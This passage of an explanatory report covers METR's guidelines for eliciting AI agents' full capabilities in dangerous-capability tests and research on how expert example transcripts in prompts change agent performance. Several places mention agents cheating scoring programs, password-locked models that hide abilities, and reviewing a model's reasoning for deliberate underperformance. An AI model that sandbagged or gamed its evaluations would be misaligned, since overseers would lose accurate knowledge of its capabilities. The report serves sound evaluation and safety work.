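| 5 | The agent checked every step and ran out of tokens | Tradeoff | None, since a reminder about the budget had solved this on the development set but did not help here | Failure |
| 6 | The browsing tool failed to show a table on one website | Tradeoff | Supply the table and continue, as the evaluator had decided to do on the development set | Success |

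Three of the six runs become successes, so the adjusted score is (4 + 3)/10, or 70%. METR classes browsing problems like the one in run 6 as tradeoffs, even though it looks like an ordinary bug, because the repair may work for only one website.

Other choices within the guidelines would have given different scores. If the evaluator had counted run 2 as a success straight away, as METR permits, the agent would have scored 80%. If the evaluator had tried to improve the browsing tool during development and then counted any remaining failures as failures, run 6 would not have been changed to a success and the agent would have scored 60%. To interpret any of these scores, readers need to know the original score and how the evaluator treated each run. The adjusted score of 70% is a forecast of what an agent could achieve after some easy repairs. It is no longer strictly a lower bound, because no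 agent has achieved it unaided.

### Patching in the GPT-4o report

METR tried patching on real runs when it evaluated GPT-4o. It gave the model a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a way to submit answers, and tested it on 77 tasks in 30 groups. The tasks ranged from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to training a program to recognise monkey species by their calls. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of the 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs.

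For the patching test, METR chose ten failed runs, on five tasks, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support, often just before submitting an answer. METR returned the task environment to its state before the mistake, had the model generate several possible next actions, and continued with the first that avoided the mistake. It repeated this whenever the agent made another unsupported leap. After these corrections, the agent succeeded in four of the ten runs.

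Success in four of ten cases is encouraging, but the test was weak. METR did not rerun the same ten cases from the same points without screening the actions, so some of the successes may have come from a second chance rather than from the correction. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 12% to 74%. METR had also picked runs from tasks on which spurious failures were likely. For these reasons, we can't multiply 51% by 40% and conclude that a fifth of all GPT-4o's failures would turn into successes.

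On the other hand, METR corrected only one type of mistake. Three of the six runs that still failed did so because the agent kept repeating the same or nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens. METR lists repetitive behaviour as a spurious failure, so correcting it might have allowed some of those runs to succeed too.

A scaffold that made these corrections without human help would need a way to detect the mistakes. METR tested whether GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, could tell when the agent's last action did not follow from its reasoning, and it answered correctly in all 20 cases METR tried. But a useful checker must also accept sound actions, and METR did not report how often GPT-4 Turbo would have objected to those.

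### Where example transcripts fit

METR does not discuss example transcripts in the guidelines, but it does discuss a closely related case, where an agent fails because it lacks information. METR counts the failure as spurious if the agent lacked a few facts or pieces of advice that apply generally, such as today's date or how its tools work, because the evaluator can put the same text in every prompt. If the agent lacked a hint that matters only for a particular task, METR counts the failure as real.

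This distinction seems to apply to example transcripts too. A transcript that shows the agent how to run a command, edit a file and submit an answer fixes a spurious failure, provided the evaluator uses it for every task. It may also substitute for some of the basic training METR recommends if the evaluator can't fine-tune the model. But a transcript that demonstrates the particular trick a test task requires gives the agent a hint, and the agent's success then hides what METR would call a real failure.

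The transcript of the repair to report.py shows both general working habits and a specific solution. Whether a transcript is acceptable therefore depends on the test tasks as well as its contents.

Working habits may also involve tradeoffs. An expert who checks every intermediate result sets a good example for a short task, but perhaps a bad one for a long task with a tight budget. By METR's logic, an evaluator should choose example transcripts by how well they work on the development set, then keep them fixed for the test set. The transcripts should also come from tasks outside the test set. METR states this rule explicitly for training data, and the same reason applies to prompts.

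### Review and warning signs

The guidelines leave a good deal to the evaluator's judgement, so METR suggests that a third party check the work by reading the test transcripts. Every run that counts as a failure needs an explanation, and the failure must be real or a tradeoff. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It did not appear on the development set.
- It is a real failure that the evaluator tried to remove during development, without success.
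- It is a tradeoff that the evaluator fixed during development, but the fix did not carry over to the test set.
- It remained after the evaluator had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

In the invented example, run 5 passes this review because the reminder about the budget did not carry over. Run 4 passes if the agent had not made that kind of mistake on the development tasks. If it had, the reviewer would look for evidence that the evaluator tried to correct it.

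The evaluator should also look for odd patterns in the scores. If an agent gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, the instructions may be ambiguous or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. Success rates should start near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Successes on very hard tasks may mean an agent can guess the answer. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluator has fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks. In that case, METR recommends testing a less specialised version to check whether the extra tuning has lowered the test score.

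Excluding or repeating runs affected by spurious failures should never lower the total score, and METR regards a significant drop as evidence that the evaluator is gaming the test. A developer may benefit from a low score, since a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can lead to delays and expensive precautions.

The evaluator checks the whole procedure by applying it to a reference model such as GPT-4 and seeing whether the score is reasonable. METR intended to publish an expected score after a full trial. The evaluator can also try it on a password-locked model, to find out whether the procedure would reveal an ability that a model does not normally show.

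### The final declaration

Evaluators finish by writing a report that explains every run that scored below the maximum and discusses any warning signs. METR also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time.

The first statement requires only that evaluators know of no approach that would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR does not expect them to rule out that another team might find one by trying 100 strategies. In its report on GPT-4o, METR wrote that it was not aware of any simple change, one that would take a few hours, that would substantially improve the agent. The same report judged half of the agent's failures to be plausibly fixable by general means, so an evaluator can make such a statement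 honestly even when the elicitation gap is large.

How long evaluators have searched also matters. According to METR's example protocol, which accompanies the guidelines, a developer's team that finds no large gains in a month has moderately good evidence that nobody else will find them without a large effort. However, the team may have missed a simple trick through bad luck, and later progress in building agents may make large gains easier to find. METR therefore proposes checking declarations afterwards by asking another team to improve on the score and by comparing the forecast with how well later agents perform.

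### Safeguards against overestimation

Correcting failures raises scores, so METR adds some protection against scores that are too high. The main danger is that the model has memorised solutions. METR says developers should keep solutions to test tasks out of the training data. If an evaluator finds that memorisation has significantly raised the score on a task, they should drop that task and recalculate the total.

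An evaluator needs specific evidence to drop a task, such as the agent quoting an existing solution word for word, scoring well while showing a poor understanding of the problem, or writing a finished program in one go when even a good programmer would have to experiment. An unusually high score is not enough on its own, because otherwise an evaluator could discard the tasks on which a model shows dangerous ability.

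A run can also succeed for a spurious reason, such as when a bug makes the scoring program accept a wrong answer. METR allows an evaluator to change and rerun such a task only if there is a clear bug in the task or the agent, or if people who repeat the task now find it significantly easier than before. The evaluator thus needs stronger grounds to discount a success than to discount a failure. This bias suits a safety test, where underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. It would suit a comparison of commercial products less well, because the model whose failures received the most attention would gain the most.

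### Effects on the design of tests

An evaluator who wants to follow this procedure has to plan for it when building the test. The first requirement in the example protocol is more than one set of tasks. METR suggested using its public tasks for development and its unpublished ones for the final test, with extra tasks for training the agent. Ideally, the sets would differ about as much as the test tasks differ from real work. The drop in score from one set to the next would then give some idea of how much of the agent's skill would carry over to real work.

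METR did not consider keeping test tasks secret a high priority. A developer who wants a low score doesn't need to see the tasks, because a model that nobody has prepared for long independent work will do badly on all of them. Someone therefore has to verify the elicitation whether or not the tasks are secret. Secrecy matters mainly if a developer might train a model to fail those particular tasks, because general elicitation would not undo that training.

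The token budget must also be large enough that it doesn't limit the agent's score. In its experiment on post-training, METR used a budget at which the agents' scores had levelled off. Under the example protocol, the agent should instead be able to spend at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. METR saw little point in going much higher, because the agents of 2024 made poor use of extra computation.

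That observation is now out of date for hacking tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute's results with 50 million tokens show, but the rule is still useful. If a task requires 20 hours of expert work at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the labour costs $1,000, so the agent's budget should be at least $2,000. The institute's most expensive attempts cost less than $60. Because the rule is based on wages, it would have permitted far more tokens than the institute used, and it permits more as tokens get cheaper.

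Evaluators also need enough runs to separate ability from luck. If safety depends on a model staying below some threshold, and the 95% confidence interval still includes that threshold after one run of each task, the protocol lets the evaluator either run all the tasks again or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Running them again requires a statistical correction, because the evaluator looked at the results before deciding whether to continue. In both cases, someone has to read the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks. METR wanted a small team to be able to finish the whole evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars, and hoped that later versions could automate part of the reading.

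### The safety margin

To decide how much room to leave for future improvements, an evaluator needs a score on a meaningful scale. METR groups tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to 256 hours. If s₀ to s₆ are the agent's average success rates at these levels, the overall level L and the horizon H in hours are

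L = s₀ + s₁ + … + s₆

H = 4ᴸ / 60

A modest gain in success rates can change the horizon considerably. In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon H of about 1.7 hours. If further elicitation raised the 50% to 75% and the 10% to 35%, L would rise by 0.5. The horizon would then double to about 3.4 hours, since 4 to the power of 0.5 is 2.

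The evaluator adds the safety margin to the measured horizon and compares the result with a threshold agreed in advance. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs a larger margin than one that keeps them secure. METR gives no fixed size for the margin, but refers evaluators to its own measurements of the elicitation gap, which it describes as rough.

METR did commit to one threshold. If a model's measured time horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using the model, releasing it or training a successor with up to four times the effective computing power would bring a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%. It called this bound very conservative. By early 2026 the bound no longer covered the leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of more than five hours, although METR calculated it with a different formula, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

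### METR's practice since 2025

METR's routine for measuring time horizons still follows the outline of the guidelines. According to METR, staff first use a small development set to choose a scaffold and make any changes needed to remove spurious failures. They then make six independent runs of each task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program, and several people review the flagged runs. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

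Evaluators spend much of their effort on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. It also removed 15 of the original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring program made errors. Almost a third of the original tasks thus needed the kind of repair that the guidelines list under task bugs, even though METR had already used the collection to publish results on dozens of models.

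At the same time, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the move, staff ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. When METR repeated the comparison on the new tasks with three models, including GPT-4o and o3, the differences were very small. METR concluded that most of the change in its published estimates came from the new tasks and random variation. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed.

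METR has also begun to rely more on what developers tell it. When it evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such answers give evaluators information about the model that they could not get from test runs alone, but evaluators have to trust the developer's account.

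By June 2026 a shortage of difficult tasks had become a more pressing problem than elicitation. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish the bound. METR still thought the model probably could not carry out frontier research projects of several weeks fully and reliably on its own. It based this judgement partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic.

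The guidelines rely on sorting an agent's failures, so they are less useful when an agent fails few tasks. If it solves nearly everything, a better scaffold can hardly raise its score, and the elicitation gap on those tasks will look small however much ability remains untested. METR warned in May 2026 that its time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Human times for the longest tasks were also uncertain. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

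For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the developer, Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR supplemented this with a small number of its own tests. It had access to the model for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. In one task, the agent carried out open-ended research and wrote a report. Another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

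METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, chiefly because of the model's performance in the training contest and what Anthropic had reported. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text. When the developer produces most of the scores, it also does most of the elicitation, and an outside evaluator can no longer read every failed run in the way the guidelines recommend.

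*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's response to the shortage of tasks. Published on 20 November 2026, it presented new tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which its full title says "are getting harder to measure". The new collection contains much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, although they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

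Tasks of this kind let the test measure higher levels of capability, but they make METR's three classes harder to apply. A reviewer can see that a scaffold cut off the instructions, fix it and rerun the task. But if an agent proposes a dull evaluation, it might have a habit that one sentence in the prompt would change, or it might lack research judgement, and the reviewer may not be able to tell which from the transcript.

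## How does an example transcript in the prompt change what an agent does?

A language model produces each action by calculating which text is likely to come next, given everything in its context window. An example transcript changes that text and therefore the probabilities of the possible actions. If I stands for the instructions, D for the example transcripts and hₜ for the agent's own steps so far, the model draws its next action aₜ from

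P(aₜ | I, D, hₜ)

D is empty when the prompt has no examples. Examples normally stay in the context for the whole attempt, so they can affect late actions as well as early ones.

Small changes in these probabilities compound over a long task. Suppose an agent writes a valid command 90% of the time and one invalid command ends the run. Its chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If an example transcript raises the rate to 99%, the chance becomes about 61%. Most scaffolds let the agent try again after an invalid command, which makes the difference smaller, but every retry uses some of the token budget.

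### What an example can carry

The transcript of the repair to report.py contains five kinds of information. The last column shows how useful each is to an agent whose new task is to repair a program that misreads dates.

| Kind of information | In the report.py transcript | Value for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Action format | One command per step, then `submit` | Fully reusable |
| Kind of task | Repair a faulty program | Confirms what the instructions ask for |
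| Strategy | Reproduce the fault, repair it, check the repair | Reusable |
| Facts about the environment | Python and `sed` work; the files are in the current directory | Reusable if the new machine is the same |
| Answer | Remove commas before the conversion | None, unless the new task has the same fault |

The words around an example can also matter. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) had the model Vicuna-13B choose repeatedly between two options with different average rewards. The prompt told the model to imagine being a person of a certain age and contained no demonstrations. As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, the model explored less and earned more. Introducing a transcript as the work of an expert might likewise change an agent's behaviour, whatever the transcript contains. An evaluator who wants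 to measure the effect of the steps in the transcript should therefore use the same introduction in the comparison runs.

### Inferring which task is meant

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what a model does with the examples in its prompt. Which account is correct matters for elicitation, because an example that only identifies a familiar task reveals a skill the model already had, while one that teaches a new rule helps create the skill.

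Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Given several examples, it infers the concept they share in the same way. Writing c for a concept, x for the prompt and y for the output,

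P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c, x) · P(c | x), summed over all concepts c

For an agent, one such concept might be "a careful programmer at a command line". An example transcript makes that concept more probable, which makes the agent more likely to act as such a programmer would.

This account predicts that examples can have little effect at first and then a sudden one. Suppose a model initially assigns the intended concept odds of 1 to 1,000 against the alternatives, and each example is three times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. Each example then triples the odds, so the concept's probability is about 7% after four examples, 42% after six and 87% after eight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the model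 they studied most closely, the answer probabilities predicted by a Bayesian formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual ones. Their formula gives each additional example less weight than the last, so the real change is more gradual than in this illustration.

A model can do without examples once it is in the right internal state, which is another sign that examples identify a task. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran prompts with 16 examples through a model and saved its internal state at the last token. They later added the saved state to the model's calculations as it answered a question without examples. A library of states from mathematics tasks raised one model's accuracy on mathematics from 2.6% to 21.3%. A single saved state apparently stores which task the 16 examples belong to, though it probably can't store their details.

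Language models may not follow Bayes' rule strictly. Before new data arrive, a Bayesian learner's expected future prediction should equal its present one. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research in which language models failed this test. Evaluators can still use the Bayesian account as a rough guide to when examples will help.

### Copying patterns

A simpler mechanism is copying. Researchers have found parts of language models, called induction heads, that continue repeated sequences. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes their basic operation: if token b followed token a earlier in the text, the head makes b more likely when a appears again. If an agent gets an error message that also appeared in the example transcript, induction heads could make it more likely to issue the command that followed the error there.

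*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested whether induction heads contribute to in-context learning by switching off the strongest one in small open models. Copying got worse, but switching off a different component in the same layer had a similar or larger effect, so induction heads are only part of the explanation.

Agents can copy actions from an example transcript. Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on *LMAct*, a benchmark of simple games and control tasks. In one check, they put a single expert episode in the prompt and then took the model through the same episode again. All the models except o1-mini generally reproduced the expert's actions, with slightly lower accuracy at later steps. This shows that a model can find the relevant step in an example, but a new task also requires it to adapt that step.

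In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. An example shows that "big one zud" is *zud-or-um*, and the model must then complete "big many wug". The definitions give *wug-or-nak*, whereas copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

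Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since a 12-billion-parameter model from the older Pythia family copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues also tracked a model through its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word in the question began to influence the model's answer more than the closest example did, but accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. Suppressing the parts of a model that favoured copying did not make it produce the right answer. A model that copies too closely may therefore lack the ability to combine the rules, in which case an instruction not to copy won't help.

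### Learning a new mapping

Researchers test whether models learn from the content of their examples by changing the examples' labels. A typical prompt contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. Researchers score the model against the correct answer or, if they replaced the labels with symbols, against the symbol assigned to that answer.

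| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls |
| Meaningless symbols | Accuracy is near chance | Accuracy stays above chance |
| Swapped | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls below chance |

Early results supported the task-recognition explanation. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the examples' correct labels with ones chosen at random from the possible answers usually lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 when the model had to predict the label directly. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs,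 the possible answers and the format looked like.

Min and colleagues normally used 16 examples, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, varied the number of examples and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its predictions worse, and the effect grew with more examples. They also tested models on telling which of two researchers had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. Models learned to do this better than chance from examples alone.

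Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, concluded that models both recognise tasks they already know and learn new ones from the examples. When the labels were random, so that only recognition could help, even a model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples added little. When numbers, letters or symbols replaced the labels, performance improved with both model size and the number of examples. They caution that this improvement might still be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model relates the symbols to a concept it already knows.

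Swapped labels are the hardest case because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label was wrong, so it was largely following the examples. Smaller models kept using the labels' usual meanings. Google's PaLM models could follow swapped labels to some extent, but versions trained to follow instructions could not, although this training made them better at learning labels with no prior meaning. According to *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models that rely on prompts alone still have severe trouble with swapped labels, while fine-tuned models do much better.

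Most of these experiments used classification tasks and older models, so the percentages probably don't apply to current agents, but the distinctions are still useful. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, separates cases in which an example selects a routine the robot knows, combines familiar rules, or establishes an unfamiliar rule. A transcript of an ordinary software repair probably does the first or second for a model trained extensively on code, but a transcript that shows how to use an unpublished tool has to do the third. An example that contradicts the model's trained habits may have little effect, so the evaluator may need to fine-tune the model.

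### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Longer context windows let researchers put whole training sets into a prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used up to about 2,000 examples for tasks such as classifying bank customers' questions. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Shuffling 1,000 examples also changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10, so the order of the examples mattered less.

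Bertsch and colleagues then prevented distant examples from influencing one another while the model read them. The model could still use all of them to answer the new question, and its accuracy barely fell. The researchers suggest that the model mostly looks up relevant examples instead of combining them all into a general rule. If so, a large collection helps mainly because it is more likely to contain a close match to the question.

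Adding more examples doesn't always help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B stopped improving quite early on the one dataset Bertsch and colleagues gave them. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving with more examples on tasks that depended on knowledge, but did not benefit on some that required more reasoning. Agent tasks usually require both, and each transcript is hundreds of times longer than a labelled question, so evaluators can't assume that adding transcripts will produce the same gains.

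### Choosing and matching the source run

To prepare an example transcript, an evaluator first needs a successful run that an agent could imitate. For the shooting game Phoenix, Ruoss and colleagues had about 20,000 episodes that another AI system had recorded while it learned to play. From the last 2,048, when the system played best, they kept the 256 with the highest scores over the period they planned to test. For a task in which the agent controls a simulated running cheetah, the physics software had changed since the recordings, and the old actions no longer earned the same rewards. The researchers replayed all the candidate episodes in the current software and kept the 1,000 with the highest new scores. An evaluator with an old command-line transcript should likewise rerun its commands in the current software, because a newer version of a program may produce different output or reject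 a command.

The example also has to suit the new task. Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with ones that shared the most words with the new question. On the bank questions, matching added 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but only 4.9 when it held 1,500. A prompt for an agent usually has room for only a few transcripts, so the choice probably matters a lot. However, the closest match is also the most likely to give away the answer.

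Choosing an example of the right kind of task may matter more than choosing the best run. *Any2Act* (2026) tested this with a system that controls a robot after seeing a demonstration. The error in the system's predicted movements was nearly the same with each of five demonstrations of the same task, but 59% higher with a demonstration of another task. An evaluator could similarly compare an agent's performance with no example, with an example of an unrelated task that uses the same tools, and with an example of a related task. The gain from the unrelated example would roughly measure the value of showing the format and general habits, and any further gain from the related example would come from its more specific content.

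### Trimming, converting and marking the transcript

Raw transcripts often contain long outputs, such as a log of 3,000 lines in which one line matters. The evaluator can keep the lines that explain the next action and replace the rest with a short note, such as "2,900 lines omitted". If the evaluator cuts the important line, the expert in the transcript seems to guess the right repair, and the agent may imitate the guessing. Cutting every failed attempt is also risky, because then the example never shows how to recover from a mistake.

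The evaluator must then convert the transcript into the format the agent uses. A recording of a human expert may contain typing errors, several open windows and mouse clicks, while the agent can only send one command at a time. Ruoss and colleagues rejected actions that had the right meaning but the wrong format, so an example in another format could have taught their agents to write actions that would be rejected. If the agent normally writes out its reasoning, the evaluator must also decide whether to add reasoning to the example. Reasoning added afterwards is a reconstruction and may leave out what the expert noticed.

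The format also determines how many examples fit in the prompt. In LMAct, a model might have room for only 16 episodes with pictures of the game but up to 256 with the same information as text.

Finally, the prompt must show where the example ends and the live task begins. LMAct puts its parts in this order:

1. A general instruction to identify the behaviour in the demonstrations and reproduce it in a new situation.
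2. The expert episodes, each a series of observations and actions.
3. The line "This is the current situation:".
4. The agent's own observations and actions so far.
5. For some models and tasks, a list of legal actions and a request to explain the choice briefly.

The expert episodes stay the same throughout an attempt, while the agent's own record grows. The researchers tested each optional part and kept it only where it improved the score. Clearly separating the example from the new task is especially useful at a command line, where an agent may otherwise look for a file that appears only in the example, such as report.py. The evaluator can say that the example's files do not exist in the new task and give the example's directory a different name.

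### Full transcripts, excerpts and summaries

A full transcript preserves the order of the work, the exact commands and the response to each error. An excerpt shows one useful episode, perhaps how the expert recovered from a failed installation, but may omit why it was needed. A written summary can state the general procedure, such as reproducing the fault, making the smallest repair and then testing it on new data, but the agent has to work out the commands itself.

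In Yang and colleagues' experiment, removing the closest example from the prompt made the copied answer less likely. A summary may also reduce copying because it contains no specific step to copy. But an agent that struggles with the tool format may need to see the actual commands. An evaluator could give the agent a summary of the method with a short excerpt to show the format, and compare this with a full transcript on the development set.

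The main practical difference is length. In the table, three examples stay in the prompt for 50 steps. The lengths of the excerpt and the summary are assumptions.

| Form | Tokens per example | Tokens for three examples | Tokens read over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 40,000 | 120,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Excerpt | 8,000 | 24,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Written summary | 800 | 2,400 | 120,000 |

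Three full transcripts fill 60% of a 200,000-token context window and leave 80,000 tokens for the instructions and the agent's work. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, a 50-step attempt uses 75,000 tokens and only just fits, but a 60-step attempt would exceed the window.

The count reaches 6 million tokens because the model receives the whole prompt again at every step. Many providers reduce the cost by caching: they store the calculations for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuse them. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the first reading costs as much as 120,000 ordinary tokens and the other 49 together cost as much as 588,000, for a total of about 708,000 instead of 6 million. To benefit, the evaluator has to put the examples before the agent's growing record and keep them identical from step to step.

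Using the same examples for every task saves more computation because every attempt can reuse the same cache. With their largest sets of examples, Bertsch and colleagues found that a fixed random set scored at most 5 points below one matched to each question. The 51.5-point difference with a single example suggests that the loss could be much larger with three transcripts.

Caching does not free space in the context window, and it may not save tokens from the agent's budget either, depending on how the evaluator counts them. The UK AI Security Institute used a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its earlier hacking tests. If every reading of the examples counted towards that limit, three full transcripts would exhaust it during step 21, before counting any of the agent's own work. A comparison between agents with and without examples should therefore state whether repeated readings count.

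### How examples can do harm

Example transcripts take up space in the context window that the agent could otherwise use for the task. The agent therefore reaches the end of the window sooner, or its scaffold has to summarise earlier steps more often. If the scaffold also summarises the examples, the summary may omit their exact commands partway through the attempt. Models that reason before they act also need space for that reasoning at each step. On a simple navigation task, o1-mini and o1-preview needed an allowance of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 output tokens per action to do their best, and with much less they often ran out before they gave an answer.

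Adding examples can lower performance even when they all fit in the context window. Ruoss and colleagues call this "in-context interference". On the cheetah task, most models gained from one or two expert episodes and did worse with more. On a navigation task with the map drawn in text characters, most also got worse as the number of examples grew. The models generally still chose legal actions, but less effective ones. The researchers did not find the cause. The order of the examples is one possible factor. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy was 25.7 points lower than with a mixed order. Placing similar transcripts side by side might have a comparable effect on agents, but a classification test alone is not enough evidence for that.

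Agents may also copy an example's mistakes. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) found that adding more examples with shuffled labels hurt performance more, and that the larger model was affected more than the smaller one because it was better at learning the false pattern. A capable agent could similarly copy an expert's unnecessary command or unsafe shortcut. An example can also override an instruction. In *Any2Act*, a robot succeeded in only 23.7% of trials when the demonstration contradicted the instruction. On two tasks where the order of the steps mattered, it followed the instructed order in 14% and 32% of trials. A language-model agent may give more weight to instructions, but an evaluator should still check that the example is consistent with them.

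The agent's own steps can become bad examples too. Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to information near the question, and in a long attempt the agent's latest actions are much nearer to it than the expert's. In the game Phoenix, models tended to repeat actions even when the prompt included expert episodes. Holding down the fire button produced only one shot, so they scored no better than random play.

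An expert's method may not suit the model. Ruoss and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish as an expert and gave it 50 milliseconds to search for each move. The transcripts show its moves but not the search behind them. For crosswords, the expert filled in the known solutions in random order, which shows the format but not how to solve a clue. A human expert may rely on a diagram the agent can't view, or recognise a fault from experience and skip the tests a less experienced person would need.

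The problem is worse when the expert knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose an expert already knows which file holds a server's password and opens that file at once. An agent that imitates this step will open files without any reason to expect a password there, and may then act as if it had found one. Ruoss and colleagues avoided tasks with hidden information partly for this reason. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking the expert to start with only the instructions and tools the agent will have, and to look up each fact during the recording.

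## Do expert transcripts make agents perform better?

In most published experiments, agents completed more of their tasks when researchers put an expert's attempts in the prompt. The average gains in studies from 2025 and 2026 range from 4 to 69 percentage points. But in the most thorough test of large numbers of examples, Ruoss and colleagues found that adding more of them usually made no difference.

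The expert transcripts came from people, stronger models or specialised programs. Some showed the test task itself, and others showed a different task that used the same tools. An agent that has seen its own task completed only has to follow the procedure, while one that has seen a different task has to work out which parts apply.

### Recordings of the same task

*UI-Mate* (2026) presents an agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Tencent's researchers tested it with demonstrations of the same tasks it had to complete. A stronger agent produced most of the demonstrations, and human annotators cut out detours and finished anything it had left undone. The researchers say the edited demonstrations contain no task-specific answers, such as the values in a document.

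The scaffold divides the recording into subtasks, and at each step the prompt contains a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed actions only for the current one. In the control runs, the agent had the same instructions, starting conditions, step limit and grader, but no demonstration.

Averaged over three runs per task, the agent fully completed 35.4% of 33 office tasks with a demonstration and 17.2% without one. It took more steps with a demonstration (an average of 216, compared with 173), because without one it often stopped after doing part of the work. On 30 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, a demonstration raised its average score over five runs from 40.3% to 65.8%. Eighteen of these tasks improved, eight stayed the same and four got worse. The OSWorld gain is a poor guide to other tasks, because the researchers had picked tasks that the agent failed and a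 stronger agent could solve.

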